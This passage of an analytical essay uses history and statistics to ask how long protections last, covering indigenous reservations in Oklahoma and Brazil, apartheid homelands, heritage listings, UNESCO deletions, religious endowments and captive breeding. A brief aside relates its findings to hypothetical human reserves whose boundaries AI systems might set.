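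The *McGirt* decision restored a boundary within which the tribes and the federal government, rather than the state, prosecute Native Americans. No private owner lost any land. Oklahoma's highest criminal court soon ruled that convictions that were already final would stand. Then, in *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Supreme Court let the state prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native Americans on reservations. That vote was also five to four, but one justice in the *McGirt* majority had died and her successor joined the other side. In 2025 Oklahoma's supreme court held that *McGirt* did not exempt a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the reservation from state income tax.

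A forgotten promise can therefore regain some force after more than a century if nobody formally cancelled it. In Oklahoma, though, how much force it regained depended on a single seat on the court, and Congress could still abolish the reservations.

### What full rights do for a forest

Recovery has gone further in parts of Brazil, where indigenous territories cover a large share of the Amazon. Brazil recognises these territories in stages. Officials study a claim and mark its boundary, and the president then declares that the land belongs to its people, a final step called homologation. This gives them permanent possession, according to *Collective property rights lead to secondary forest growth in the Brazilian Amazon* (Baragwanath 2023). Outsiders can do little to contest it, and companies can extract resources only after consulting the communities and Congress. Researchers call these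 full property rights, but the state formally remains the owner, so the communities hold less than a private farmer's title.

*Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Baragwanath and Bayi, 2020) tested whether the last step makes a difference. Indigenous territories, like nature reserves, may lie on remote land, so the study used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to compare places just inside a territory's border with places just outside. Such places are usually alike in soil, slope and distance from a road, so a sudden change at the border is probably due to the border itself.

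The researchers then used the date of homologation to separate the effect of full rights from the effect of the territory's presence. Deforestation was significantly lower inside the border only where the people had full rights. ENN's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest*, which carries the university's account of the study, gives the average reduction as 66%.

The estimate applies to land near the borders, where outside pressure is often greatest, and may not hold deep inside a territory. It could also be too high if loggers who were kept out cut more trees next door, since that would widen the gap between the two sides of the border without saving as much forest. An earlier study by BenYishay and colleagues (2017) found no effect on forest cover from a programme that formalised the land rights of several hundred communities.

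Other research supports the idea that clear rights help. *Formalizing tenure of Indigenous lands improved forest outcomes in the Atlantic Forest* (Benzeev, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found benefits in a different and much more heavily cleared region. *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* (Pacheco and Meyer, 2022) compared six kinds of land tenure across Brazil and found that, in most settings, public land with poorly defined rights had more deforestation than any other kind.

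One likely reason is that clearing contested land can help someone claim it, but only until the president has signed. UC San Diego's *Indigenous property rights protect the Amazon rainforest* describes loggers and miners who move onto such land to gain title by showing that they are using it productively. The benefit also depends on the inhabitants, who have their own reasons to keep the forest and can report intruders or confront them.

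### Brazil's dispute over 1988

Because homologation is valuable, it matters a great deal who may apply for it. Brazil's constitution of 1988 recognised indigenous peoples' rights to the lands they traditionally occupy and gave the state five years to mark them all out. The state has still not finished. Farming interests argue for a cut-off date, the *marco temporal*, under which a people can claim only land that it held or was disputing in court on 5 October 1988, when the constitution took effect.

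The argument for the cut-off date is that it gives landowners certainty. Some farmers bought their land in good faith, with documents from the state, and without a cut-off they cannot know whether someone will claim it later. But the date also benefits whoever drove a people out before 1988, since people expelled by then who had no means to sue would lose their claim. Similarly, Oman cited the poaching of its oryx as grounds for shrinking their sanctuary.

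In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the cut-off was unconstitutional. Within days Congress passed a law that restored it (Jovem Pan, *Fachin suspende julgamento de recursos contra decisão sobre Marco Temporal*, 2026). President Lula vetoed part of the law, but Congress overrode his veto before the end of the year (Último Segundo, *STF julga recursos de partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal*, 2026).

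In December 2025 the court struck down the cut-off again but kept most of the rest of the law. Landowners, states and municipalities may now take part in the process from the beginning. Landowners who have a document showing that the state granted them the land can also claim compensation for the land itself, not just for buildings and crops. Indigenous organisations consider this a serious setback, partly because the added expense is likely to slow the process.

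The judges gave the government ten years to finish every pending case. If it misses the deadline, it must pay the affected communities every month, according to Correio Braziliense's *Gilmar vota para manter íntegra de decisão sobre marco temporal* (2026). Delays previously cost the government nothing.

Appeals against the ruling came before the court in June 2026, and its president, Edson Fachin, suspended them to take more time. They resumed on 7 August and stopped again a week later, when a judge asked for a further review, according to Brasil de Fato's *STF suspende julgamento de recursos sobre o Marco Temporal* (2026). The judges disagree mainly over how easily landowners should qualify for compensation.

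Congress has meanwhile kept trying to weaken indigenous land rights. Combate Racismo Ambiental's *Câmara faz ofensiva contra direitos indígenas em meio a julgamento decisivo* (2026) describes a bill in the lower house that would dismantle the administrative procedure for marking out territories. *Por que e como a PEC 48/2023, que institui o marco temporal* (Ventura Fernández, 2026) reports that the Senate has also passed an amendment that would write the cut-off date into the constitution, and that the amendment was before the lower house by October 2026. Both accounts come from Cimi, a Catholic organisation that campaigns for indigenous rights. The amendment is the more serious threat, because the court would find it much harder to strike down a change to the constitution than an ordinary law.

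Peoples with settled borders face a different question about the minerals under their land. On 13 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court gave Congress two years to regulate mining in indigenous territories, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *STF dá prazo de 2 anos para Congresso regulamentar mineração indígena*. The case concerned the Cinta Larga, who have diamonds on their land. Their lawyers argued that they were "sitting on a fortune" and depended on government aid because they could not legally exploit it. Justice Flávio Dino said that 37 years without rules had left mining to criminal gangs instead of protecting the Cinta Larga from it.

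Under the interim rules, the government must remove outside miners within 120 days and ask the Cinta Larga whether they want mining. If they do, their own cooperatives may mine up to 1% of the territory. The federal government opposed the decision and said that the prospect of legal mining had already drawn more invaders. Apib, the national indigenous association, was also wary. It pointed to Australia, where mining had not reduced the inequality that Aboriginal people face.

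### Peoples who avoid contact

A people that avoids all outsiders cannot go to court or vote on a mining plan, so it depends on its guarantor even more than the Cinta Larga do. Survival International estimated in 2025 that at least 196 such groups remain in ten countries, most of them in the Brazilian Amazon, and warned that half could disappear within ten years. Both numbers are rough, because the organisation campaigns for these peoples and nobody can count them accurately.

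The case for leaving isolated peoples alone rests mainly on what happened after earlier contacts. Brazilian officials made contact with the Panará in 1973, while the government was building a road through their land. Two years later, only 79 of several hundred were alive. Most of the others had died of introduced diseases. In 1987 Brazil stopped seeking out isolated peoples and began to protect the areas where they live, intervening only if a group is in danger.

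The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill challenged this policy in *Science* in 2015. They argued that small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run, and that most will eventually meet outsiders anyway. In their view, a planned contact, with doctors who stay for months, would kill far fewer people than an accidental one with loggers. Indigenous organisations and Brazilian officials replied that many of these groups clearly refuse contact by fleeing or shooting at outsiders, and that governments have a poor record of keeping medical teams in place.

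A government that leaves an isolated group alone today can still send doctors next year, but it cannot undo contact. This argument for waiting weakens if the government also fails to keep loggers and miners out, because the group then risks accidental contact without the preparation that planned contact would allow.

Some governments fail to protect land for indigenous peoples. Peruvian law allows extraction in reserves for isolated peoples if the state considers it a public necessity. In September 2025 a Peruvian government commission rejected a proposed reserve of about 1.2 million hectares on the Yavarí Mirim river, which indigenous organisations had sought for more than twenty years.

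Brazil protected about 8,000 hectares for a single man, the last survivor of a people whom ranchers had probably killed. Officials monitored him from a distance for 26 years until they found him dead in 2022, and local landowners then asked for the land.

### Homelands that served their designers

In South Africa, the government used reserves to take rights away from black people, who were more than two-thirds of the population. A 1913 law allowed them to own or rent land only in reserves that made up about 7% of the country. Parliament later raised this limit to about 13%. From the 1950s the apartheid government turned the reserves into ten ethnic "homelands", each with its own administration. Between 1976 and 1981 it declared four of them independent, but no other country recognised them.

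South Africa's homelands formally had more self-government than any reservation in the United States, but they let the government treat black South Africans as foreigners in the rest of the country. People whom it assigned to an independent homeland lost their South African citizenship, even if they had been born in Johannesburg and had never been to the homeland. Between 1960 and 1983 the authorities forced about 3.5 million people to move, many of them into the homelands.

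Because the land could not support so many people, men left to work in white-owned mines and factories while their families stayed behind. The sociologist Harold Wolpe argued in 1972 that this kept wages low, because employers did not have to pay enough to support a family that grew some of its own food. By then the reserves were too crowded to produce much food, and he thought the government relied more and more on force to keep the system going. The homelands ceased to exist in April 1994, when the constitution that ended apartheid took effect, and their inhabitants regained full South African citizenship that year.

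A state can thus use a reserve to exclude people even while granting it powers that sound generous. The inhabitants did not choose the boundary, could not live freely outside it, and had no vote in the state that drew it. Any proposal for human-only territory should be checked for the same problems, particularly if AI systems or their owners would decide where the boundary lay.

### When the guarantor gains from the breach

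Most of these losses happened because the party that had promised to keep outsiders away, or the people it answered to, stood to gain if they came in. The American army was strong enough to keep miners out of the Black Hills and did so for a while. But the miners were citizens and the Sioux were not, so a president who used soldiers against miners would lose votes and get nothing in return. Under allotment, Congress decided how much land was surplus, and its own voters received the surplus. In South Africa, the white electorate chose the government that drew the reserves' boundaries.

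Governments had motives besides greed. Many officials believed that Native Americans would be better off as farmers, and some apartheid politicians claimed to be protecting African cultures. Such beliefs are hard to separate from self-interest, because a government that gains from breaking its guarantee has an incentive to believe that doing so will help the inhabitants.

Different parts of a state also have different interests, and protection has lasted better where the people deciding did not stand to gain from ending it. Federal judges in *McGirt* had no stake in Oklahoma's taxes or prosecutions, and Brazil's Supreme Court judges do not depend on farmers' votes as members of Brazil's Congress do. But judges rely on others to enforce their rulings, and in the Black Hills case the US Congress controlled whether they could hear the claim.

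India has protected reserved land less where developing it promised a larger gain. It still patrols the waters around North Sentinel, which has little value to developers. Great Nicobar, in the same island territory, is close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes and is home to the Shompen, most of whom avoid outsiders. In 2022 India approved a port, an airport and a new town there on about 166 km² of land, roughly half of it in a tribal reserve.

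## How well does legal protection hold for historic places and endowments?

A government that protects a historic building usually doesn't own it and wouldn't get the land if someone knocked it down. It therefore has less reason to break its promise than the US Congress had when its own voters received tribal land. The building's owner bears most of the cost of protection.

### Who paid for Grand Central?

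Under heritage laws, officials typically list buildings for their architecture or history. The owner of a listed building needs consent to alter or demolish it, and may also be unable to build above or beside it, even where ordinary planning rules would allow a tower.

By about 1970, more than half of the buildings in a national historic architecture survey begun in 1933 had been destroyed. New York City passed a law to protect its landmarks in 1965, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) explains how it worked. A commission of 11 people, including architects and a historian, chose the landmarks. Owners had to keep the exteriors in good repair at their own expense and get the commission's approval before changing them. The city avoided buying the buildings, which would have been expensive and might have turned many of them into museums.

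In 1967 the commission made Grand Central Terminal, a railway station, a landmark over the objections of its owner, Penn Central. The company was short of money, and a few months later it agreed to let a developer put an office tower over the station for at least $3 million a year once the tower was finished. The tower would have displaced shops paying up to $1 million a year in rent, so Penn Central stood to gain at least $2 million a year. The commission rejected both designs for the tower. It called one, which would have put 55 storeys on top of the station, "an aesthetic joke". The other would have torn down part of the station.

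Penn Central argued that the city had taken the airspace above the station and owed it compensation. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. The majority reasoned that the company could still run the station as it had for 65 years and earn a reasonable return, and that a law does not take property merely by lowering its value. The dissenters objected that the owners of fewer than one in a thousand of the city's buildings were paying for something everyone enjoyed. Sharing Penn Central's loss among all New Yorkers would have cost each of them roughly 30 cents a year.

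The majority also noted that the city had reduced the burden on Penn Central. Zoning rules allowed far more floor space on the site than the station used, and the city let Penn Central transfer the unused allowance to at least eight nearby sites. The Court did not decide whether these transferable rights would have been full compensation.

Grand Central's air rights eventually proved very valuable. According to The Real Deal's *JPMorgan buys 667K sf of air rights from Grand Central* (2018), JPMorgan paid $208 million for 666,766 square feet, or about $312 a square foot, to use in a new tower nearby. But the sale came 50 years after the city had refused the first tower, and the money went to later owners, not to Penn Central, which had gone bankrupt in 1970.

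Transferable rights also make a landmark safer. Once an owner has sold them, the rules no longer allow a much bigger building on the site, so the owner has less to gain from demolition. But this works only if someone wants to build nearby, because otherwise nobody will buy the rights.

The protection was conditional, because the city conceded that Penn Central could seek relief if the station ever stopped being economically viable. Grand Central could support itself, though a tower would have earned more. A reserve for beings who earn nothing could not rely on a law that lets owners seek relief when the protected property can't support itself.

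### How many listed buildings disappear?

England has figures on how often owners try to demolish protected buildings and how often officials have let them. The 1985 figures come from Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. The others are not official statistics and come from Matthew Saunders's article in *Context 188* (2026), the IHBC's journal for conservation professionals.

| Year | What the figure counts | Number | Share of all listings |
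|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Applications for complete demolition | 693 | 0.26% |
| 1985 | Consents for complete demolition | 204 | 0.06% |
| 2025 | Applications for complete demolition | About 4 | 0.001% |

At the 1985 rate, about 6% of listed buildings would be lost in a century. At the 2025 rate, losing 1% would take about a thousand years. The 1985 rate happens to match the rough estimate for the outright abolition of Amazonian reserves.

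Consents for partial demolition seem to have fallen too. There were 2,372 in 1985, besides the 204 for complete demolition. Property Reporter's *Where in England is seeing the most Grade Listed demolitions?* gives 278 for 2022, apparently for both kinds together.

Pressure to demolish fell even though land in England became much more valuable over this period, probably partly because people can live in most listed buildings or rent them out, and many buyers will pay extra for an old house. Recent buyers also knew about the restrictions when they agreed on a price, whereas Penn Central had them imposed on it.

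English law is much more permissive about changes. *Planning Statistics*, published by Historic England, the government's heritage adviser, records about 25,600 decisions on altering or extending listed buildings in 2023/24, 92% of them approvals. That is about one approved change a year for every 16 listings. The approval rate suggests that officials mostly negotiate changes rather than prevent them, though it doesn't show how many owners scaled back their plans beforehand.

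Neglect is a greater danger than demolition. *Endangered Spaces* (2026), by Historic Houses, an association of private owners, reports that 4,891 sites were on the official heritage at risk register in November 2025. The number of secular buildings in the top two grades on the register rose from 756 in 2022 to 820 in 2025. Historic England added 138 sites in 2025 and removed 129 for positive reasons, such as repairs. It gave £7.4 million to 123 sites in 2024/25, an average of about £60,000 each, which is a small sum for repairing a medieval church.

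The real number at risk is probably much higher. Over 90% of listed buildings are in the lowest grade, Grade II, and Historic England's *HAR statistics method statement 2025* (2025) explains that the register leaves out most secular buildings in that grade outside London.

A government can also avoid the conflict by never listing a building. Ministers usually accept Historic England's advice on what to list. But the Twentieth Century Society, which campaigns for modern architecture, found that they had rejected it ten times in the four years to September 2025, including eight times in the last year. One of the buildings was Norman Foster's terminal at Stansted Airport. Since these buildings were never listed, their demolition would not appear in any count of listed buildings lost.

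### Three deletions in almost fifty years

The World Heritage List is the best-known international form of protection. Under a 1972 convention, governments nominate places of "outstanding universal value" and promise to look after them. A committee of 21 countries decides what goes on the list and can remove a place that loses the qualities it was listed for. It can also put a site on a danger list as a warning.

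Xinhua's *25 new properties added to UNESCO World Heritage List* (2026) puts the total at 1,273 sites after the July 2026 session. The World Heritage Committee has deleted only three. The list has grown fairly steadily since 1978, so its sites have together spent about 30,000 years on it. Three deletions in that time imply that each site's chance of deletion is 0.01% a year, or about 1% in a century.

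The timing of the deletions makes the rate less reassuring. The first was Oman's Arabian Oryx Sanctuary, in 2007, because the government had cut the protected area by 90%. By then only 65 oryx were left there, including about four breeding pairs, according to UN News' *Oman sanctuary first site to be removed from UNESCO’s World Heritage List*.

The second was the Elbe valley in Dresden, Germany, which joined the list in 2004. The city wanted to build a four-lane bridge there, and its residents had voted for one in 2005. The World Heritage Committee put the valley on the danger list in 2006. In 2008 it asked for a tunnel instead and gave opponents another year to stop the bridge, according to UN News' *German site maintains World Heritage status*. They didn't succeed, and the committee deleted the site in 2009, regretting in its decision that its "entreaties" at three annual sessions had failed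 to protect the valley. DW's *Dresden loses UNESCO status* (2009) cites a poll in which more than half of the city's people were willing to give up the title.

Liverpool's waterfront, also listed in 2004, was the third site to lose World Heritage status. Dezeen's *Liverpool stripped of World Heritage status due to waterfront developments* reports that UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, objected to a £5.5 billion redevelopment of the docks. There were also plans for a football stadium. In 2021 the committee voted 13 to 5 for deletion, one vote more than the two-thirds it needed, according to Inquirer's *UNESCO removes Liverpool from world heritage list* (2021). The city's mayor called the decision "incomprehensible" and said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Liverpool loses UNESCO World Heritage status* that the site had never been in better condition, after hundreds of millions of pounds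 of investment. Her point has some force, because the investment in building on the docks may also have paid for their repair.

In each case the committee acted after the government or city had made its choice. Deletion is a penalty for losing a site, so the number of deletions is a poor measure of how many sites are losing what made them valuable. A site can also stay on the list after severe damage. Islamic State blew up two of the main temples at Palmyra, in Syria, in 2015, but Palmyra is still a World Heritage site.

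The threat of deletion may still prevent some losses. The committee put Cologne Cathedral on the danger list in 2004 because of towers planned across the Rhine, and removed it in 2006 after the city limited their height. Vienna's historic centre went on the danger list in 2017 over a planned high-rise and came off in July 2026, as Bizcommunity's *Unesco adds 25 new World Heritage Sites* reports. Cologne apparently valued the title more than the towers, whereas Dresden gave up its title to build a bridge. The committee can embarrass a state that breaches its commitments, but protection still depends on that state because it controls the land.

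### Money set aside for ever

Money can also form a reserve. In a perpetual endowment, a donor gives property for a purpose, and trustees keep the capital and spend only some of what it earns. If the fund earns a return *r* above inflation and spends a share *s* of its value each year, its real value after *t* years will be (1 + *r* − *s*)^*t* times its starting value.

An endowment that earns 5% a year and spends 4% grows to 2.7 times its original value in a century, while a fund that earns the same and spends nothing grows to 131 times. The endowment can therefore support its purpose forever, even though its share of total wealth shrinks. Nobody has to vote to fund it each year, but it needs courts to hold its trustees to its terms and a government that leaves it alone.

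In the Middle Ages, endowments could grow as a share of the economy. Donors kept giving land to English monasteries, which almost never sold any. Lawyers called this *mortmain*, or "dead hand", and from 1279 such gifts needed royal permission. The monasteries' land was valuable, produced steady rents, and could not be moved out of the king's reach.

### Henry VIII and the monasteries

Henry VIII broke with the Pope in 1534 and made himself head of the English church. The next year his officials surveyed the church's income to tax it, which also gave them a list of what the crown could seize. By most estimates, the monasteries' income was larger than the crown's ordinary revenue.

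In 1536 Parliament closed the religious houses with incomes of less than £200 a year. The act accused them of sinful living but praised the "great and solemn" monasteries, where it said religion was well kept. By 1541 the great monasteries had closed too. Some abbots surrendered in return for pensions, and the government executed three who did not cooperate. More than 800 religious houses closed in England and Wales.

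The monasteries had many supporters, but few were powerful. Tens of thousands of people in the north of England rebelled in 1536, partly to defend the monasteries. The king negotiated until they went home, then had their leaders executed.

Henry VIII sold most of the monasteries' land within about ten years of seizing it, largely to pay for wars with France and Scotland. The sales gave thousands of landowners a reason to oppose any return of the land to the monasteries. When his daughter Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let the landowners keep it, and the Pope's representative agreed.

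Henry wanted the monasteries' wealth, but he also saw the monks as loyal to the Pope, and reformers thought much of what the monks did was superstition. In 1547 the government of Henry's son Edward also took endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, arguing that such prayers were useless. An endowment can become vulnerable when those in power stop believing in its purpose.

The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge nearly met the same fate. An act of 1545 let Henry dissolve colleges, and he needed money at least as badly as before. The universities had allies at court, including the queen, Catherine Parr. At Cambridge, university men carried out the king's survey and reported that most colleges spent more than they received. One of them, Matthew Parker, later wrote of Henry's surprise that so many people could live on so little. Henry let the colleges keep their land and founded another,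 Trinity. Merton College, Oxford, founded in 1264, still has its endowment.

### Islamic endowments

A *waqf* is an Islamic endowment, usually of land or buildings. The founder gives up ownership permanently, names a purpose and appoints a manager. For centuries these endowments paid for mosques, schools, hospitals and drinking fountains, and many also supported the founder's descendants. The economist Timur Kuran argues that rich officials used them partly to shelter their wealth, because a ruler who took property dedicated to God risked losing religious support.

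This shelter worked much of the time, but rulers sometimes took the property. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II seized many endowed villages and assigned their revenue to cavalrymen, whom he needed for his wars. Religious families and dervish orders were furious. After Mehmed died in 1481, his son Bayezid II gave much of the land back. He could do this more easily than Mary in England because the state had kept ownership and the cavalrymen held only the right to collect revenue.

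In the 1810s, Egypt's governor, Muhammad Ali, took over endowed farmland throughout the country while building a modern army. He mostly spared endowed buildings in the towns and promised to support the mosques from state revenue, but this made them dependent on the state budget rather than on income from their own land. In 1826 the Ottoman government put major endowments under a single ministry, and over time it used some of their income for other purposes. Egypt's military rulers abolished family endowments in 1952, and a year later they allowed officials to redirect the income of charitable ones.

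### What the survivors had in common

The Fuggerei in Augsburg, Germany, is a housing estate for poor Catholics that the banker Jakob Fugger endowed in 1521. About 150 people live there for a basic rent of less than a euro a year. The founder's family still oversees it, and much of its income comes from forests. Many other German foundations held bonds and lost nearly everything in the inflation of 1923, although no one had seized their assets.

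| Endowment | Size compared with the state's revenue | Did the ruler need cash? | Powerful defenders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries, 1536–41 | Very large | Yes | Few | All closed; most land sold |
| Oxford and Cambridge colleges, 1545–46 | Small | Yes | Courtiers, clergy | Spared |
| Ottoman villages, 1470s | Large | Yes | Religious families | Seized; much returned |
| Egyptian farmland, 1810s | Large | Yes | Scholars with waning influence | Seized |
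| Fuggerei, since 1521 | Tiny | Often | The Fugger family | Survives |

Rulers needed cash in nearly every case, so need alone doesn't explain who lost. Size and defenders seem to have mattered more, but these few cases are not enough to separate their effects, because the colleges were small and also had defenders. Small endowments that disappeared are also easy to overlook, so the survivors may make small size look safer than it was.

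Governments can also take a small part of an endowment each year through taxes. In 2017 the United States introduced a 1.4% tax on the investment income of its richest private universities. A 2025 law raised the top rate to 8%, for universities with endowments of more than $2 million per student. At that rate, if a fund earns 8% in a year, the tax takes about 0.6% of its value. Universities below a certain size or wealth per student pay nothing.

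### Do value and crisis explain the losses?

These seizures resemble what happened to much reserved land. Pressure to take a site or fund rises with its value, and losses come in bursts when a government is short of money or power has shifted. The monasteries fit this pattern, as does the property of the French church, which the National Assembly took in November 1789 to avoid bankruptcy. On reserved land, reports of gold in the Black Hills came a year after the financial panic of 1873.

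But the pattern fails in several cases. Dresden was not in crisis when it chose to build a bridge, nor was Liverpool when it chose redevelopment. Tribes lost land under allotment for 47 years, in good times and bad. Henry began with the poorest monasteries, probably because they were the easiest to close, although the largest had far more to take.

Grand Central is the clearest exception. It stood on some of the most valuable land in the world, and in January 1975 a trial court ruled for its owner, Penn Central. New York City was close to bankruptcy and might have had to pay damages if it appealed and lost. The city appealed anyway, after a campaign that included Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. The landmark had influential defenders, and the rent from a tower would have gone to Penn Central rather than the city.

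When losses come in bursts, a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety. In 1530 some English monasteries had stood for more than five hundred years, and an estimate of their yearly risk of closure based on that record would have been close to zero. There had been warnings, however. During wars with France, English kings had seized priories that belonged to French abbeys. In the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, closed about thirty small houses to pay for colleges. Thomas Cromwell, who handled those closures for Wolsey, later ran the dissolution of the monasteries for the king.

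## Do sheltered beings and values stay what they were?

Merton College still has its medieval endowment but now uses it for very different purposes. Its founder meant to support male scholars, many of them bound for the church. The college now teaches physics and has admitted women since 1980. Few people would call that a failure. But a reserve can also keep all its land and money while its inhabitants lose the ability to live elsewhere, or come to practise their way of life only for show.

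### Species that need help for good

Most endangered species in the United States will need human help even if their numbers recover. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) call a species conservation reliant if it needs continuing management, such as trapping predators or clearing invasive plants. They put 84% of the species listed under the Endangered Species Act in this group. *Conservation-Reliant Species* (Goble, Wiens and colleagues, 2012) gives the same share for listed species with recovery plans. These are judgements about what each species will need, and nobody withdrew the help to test them.

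The piping plover, a small shorebird, nests on beaches that people also want to use. According to *Separating Proactive Conservation from Species Listing Decisions*, governments and private groups have worked for over three decades to make it fairly secure. One recovery goal is for landowners to sign long-term agreements to keep protecting it after it leaves the endangered list. *Managing Conservation Reliant Species* (Underwood, Silbernagle and colleagues, 2013) describes five Hawaiian waterbirds that also rely on people to manage their wetlands.

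The plover has not changed. It needs wardens because its beaches have become busier, and it could presumably manage on its own if the people left. Captivity can do more lasting harm because it changes the animals.

Animals in cages and hatcheries are fed regularly and have no predators, so animals that would have died young in the wild survive and breed, and tameness becomes an advantage. Frankham (2008), in *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs*, concludes that genetic adaptations to captivity are overwhelmingly harmful once the animals return to the wild. These adaptations come mainly from gene variants that are rare and harmful in the wild. The variants are partly recessive, so an animal with only one copy suffers little. They spread when captivity makes them harmless or beneficial.

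Biologists have measured the loss in steelhead trout from Oregon's Hood River, using genetic tests to match returning adults to their parents. Araki, Cooper and Blouin (2007) found that the fish later produced about 40% fewer offspring in the river for each generation of hatchery rearing, even though hatcheries release them at about a year old. At that rate, three generations would leave the fish with 22% of their original breeding success. Christie and colleagues (2012) found that the parents that did best in the hatchery had the offspring that did worst in the wild.

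Keepers have few good ways to prevent adaptation to captivity. They could make captivity more like the wild, but Frankham calls this largely impractical. They could also let every family contribute the same number of young, which slows the adaptation but, surprisingly, does not reduce the harm it causes when the animals are released.

Some species have still returned to the wild successfully, including the peregrine falcon and the black-footed ferret. *Recovery of a nearly extinct Galápagos tortoise despite minimal genetic variation* lists these and other successes, but notes that captive-bred animals survive less well after release than relocated wild animals. The trout may also be an extreme case. According to *Offspring survival changes over generations of captive breeding*, nobody knows how much most conservation programmes have changed their animals.

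These genetic findings mostly don't apply to humans on the timescales people plan for, because a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years and ten generations take 250 to 300. Humans lose learned abilities much faster. If one generation never learns to farm or set a broken bone, the next has no one to learn from. But people, unlike hatchery trout, can recover a lost skill from books and recordings.

Losing the ability to live outside a reserve does no harm as long as nobody has to leave, but it matters if the guarantor fails or wants something from the inhabitants. Congress could demand the Black Hills in exchange for food because the Sioux could no longer feed themselves by hunting.

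### Can people preserve a culture on purpose?

Children have to be persuaded to keep up their parents' way of life, whereas a kākāpō chick grows into a kākāpō without persuasion. Several philosophers have argued that this difference makes it impossible to conserve a culture the way people conserve a bird species.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that preserving a culture stops the process that kept it alive. Cultures change all the time as they trade, borrow and adapt, but to preserve one, somebody has to choose a favourite version and insist that it continue. Indigenous communities today also rely on modern courts, grants and campaigners for protection, so Waldron thinks they deceive themselves if they believe they are living as their ancestors did. He compares this to living in Disneyland, at public expense, and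 taking it for a complete way of life.

In *Multiculturalism* (1994), the German philosopher Habermas responds to Charles Taylor, who had defended Quebec's efforts to ensure it would still have French speakers in future generations. Habermas argues that a tradition continues by convincing the people who grow up in it, and that they can be convinced only if they are free to reject it. A state that guaranteed the tradition's survival would have to take that freedom away, so it would keep the customs but destroy the only process by which people make customs their own. He thinks this applies even to fairly closed groups such as the Amish.

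Habermas supports subsidies, public services and rights of self-administration for minorities, and he thinks indigenous peoples have an especially strong claim because others took over their countries. In *Multiculturalism and the Liberal State* (1995), he bases these measures on each person's right to keep the identity they grew up with. The law may make it possible for a culture to continue, but it can't guarantee that it will.

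The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka disagrees with both of them. He argues in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that free choice itself depends on a secure culture. People choose among careers, faiths and kinds of family that their language and institutions have made meaningful to them. If those institutions collapse, people have fewer real options. His argument is close to the case for a reserve, because he also holds that a minority can lose its institutions without rejecting them, since the majority can outbid it for land and outvote it on schools.

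Kymlicka answers the complaint that protection preserves a snapshot of a culture by distinguishing a culture's existence from its character at any one moment. In the 1960s most French-speaking Quebecers stopped organising their lives around the Catholic Church, but they remained a French-speaking society with its own institutions. He would protect those institutions against outsiders but not let the group restrict its own members to stay the same.

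Waldron replies that people need options but don't need them all to come from one culture. Someone can live in San Francisco, eat Chinese food and listen to Italian opera. Kymlicka answers that such a person hasn't moved between cultures, because English-speaking America has absorbed these things and offers them in its own language. That seems right about this person, but it also suggests, as Waldron argued, that cultures survive by absorbing what is foreign.

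The three philosophers disagree less about reserves than they seem to. None of them defends forcing people to keep customs they no longer want, and Habermas and Kymlicka would both give a threatened people land, money and some self-government. Waldron's objection is strongest against a reserve that pays people to keep up listed practices. Kymlicka's argument does not support such a reserve either, because he would protect a people's institutions while leaving its members free to drop any particular practice.

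### Leaving, and being kept in

If inhabitants may leave, and outside goods and ideas may come in, an enclave can empty without anyone breaching its boundary. How quickly this happens depends on births as well as departures. Suppose that every couple has the same number of children, a fixed share of the children stay, and nobody moves in. After four generations, or about a century, the population would be the following multiple of its original size:

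| Children per couple | If 50% stay | If 85% stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 42 |

The Amish are near the bottom right of this table because they have about six children per family and roughly 85% of those children join the church. A community with an ordinary modern birth rate would shrink by half in a century even if it persuaded the same share of its children to stay.

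A government can stop people leaving by force, but then they are prisoners. East Germany lost nearly three million people to the West between 1949 and 1961. In August 1961 it closed the border in Berlin, and its guards shot people who tried to cross. The population stabilised, but staying was no longer evidence that people wanted to live there.

Liberal philosophers have looked for positions between these two outcomes. In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh ranks them by how much they demand of a minority. Some liberals ask only that it keep the peace with its neighbours. Chandran Kukathas also requires it to let dissenters leave. Kymlicka goes further, asking it to respect basic liberties and the equality of the sexes among its own members.

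In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas compares a free society to a sea with many islands. On Norton's reading in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), each association sets its own rules and may enforce them on its members, and those who won't comply leave or are expelled. The society as a whole is liberal because people may move between islands, even if some islands are not liberal at all. Kukathas accepts that such a society would tolerate groups that give their children very little schooling.

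His critics object that a person can have the right to leave and still be unable to. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, argue that people need the practical means to leave as well as freedom from coercion at the border. Susan Okin sharpened the objection in 2002 by pointing out that in many traditional groups, girls get less education than boys and marry younger, so the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to.

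The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Leaving school early helps keep the community together but leaves teenagers poorly prepared for any other life. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the court should have asked the children what they wanted. The Amish do let their children decide as young adults whether to be baptised. Those who decline can usually stay in touch with their families, while those who are baptised and then leave face shunning.

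People with a right to leave also need somewhere to go. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who imagines a huge archipelago with many spare habitable islands and cheap travel between them. If people there chose to live under a harsh hierarchy, he suggests, others would have to accept it out of respect for their choice. In the actual world, where every piece of land already belongs to some state, the fact that people stay under such a hierarchy is much weaker evidence that they chose it. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, himself says that what a right of exit amounts to depends partly on the society the person would enter.

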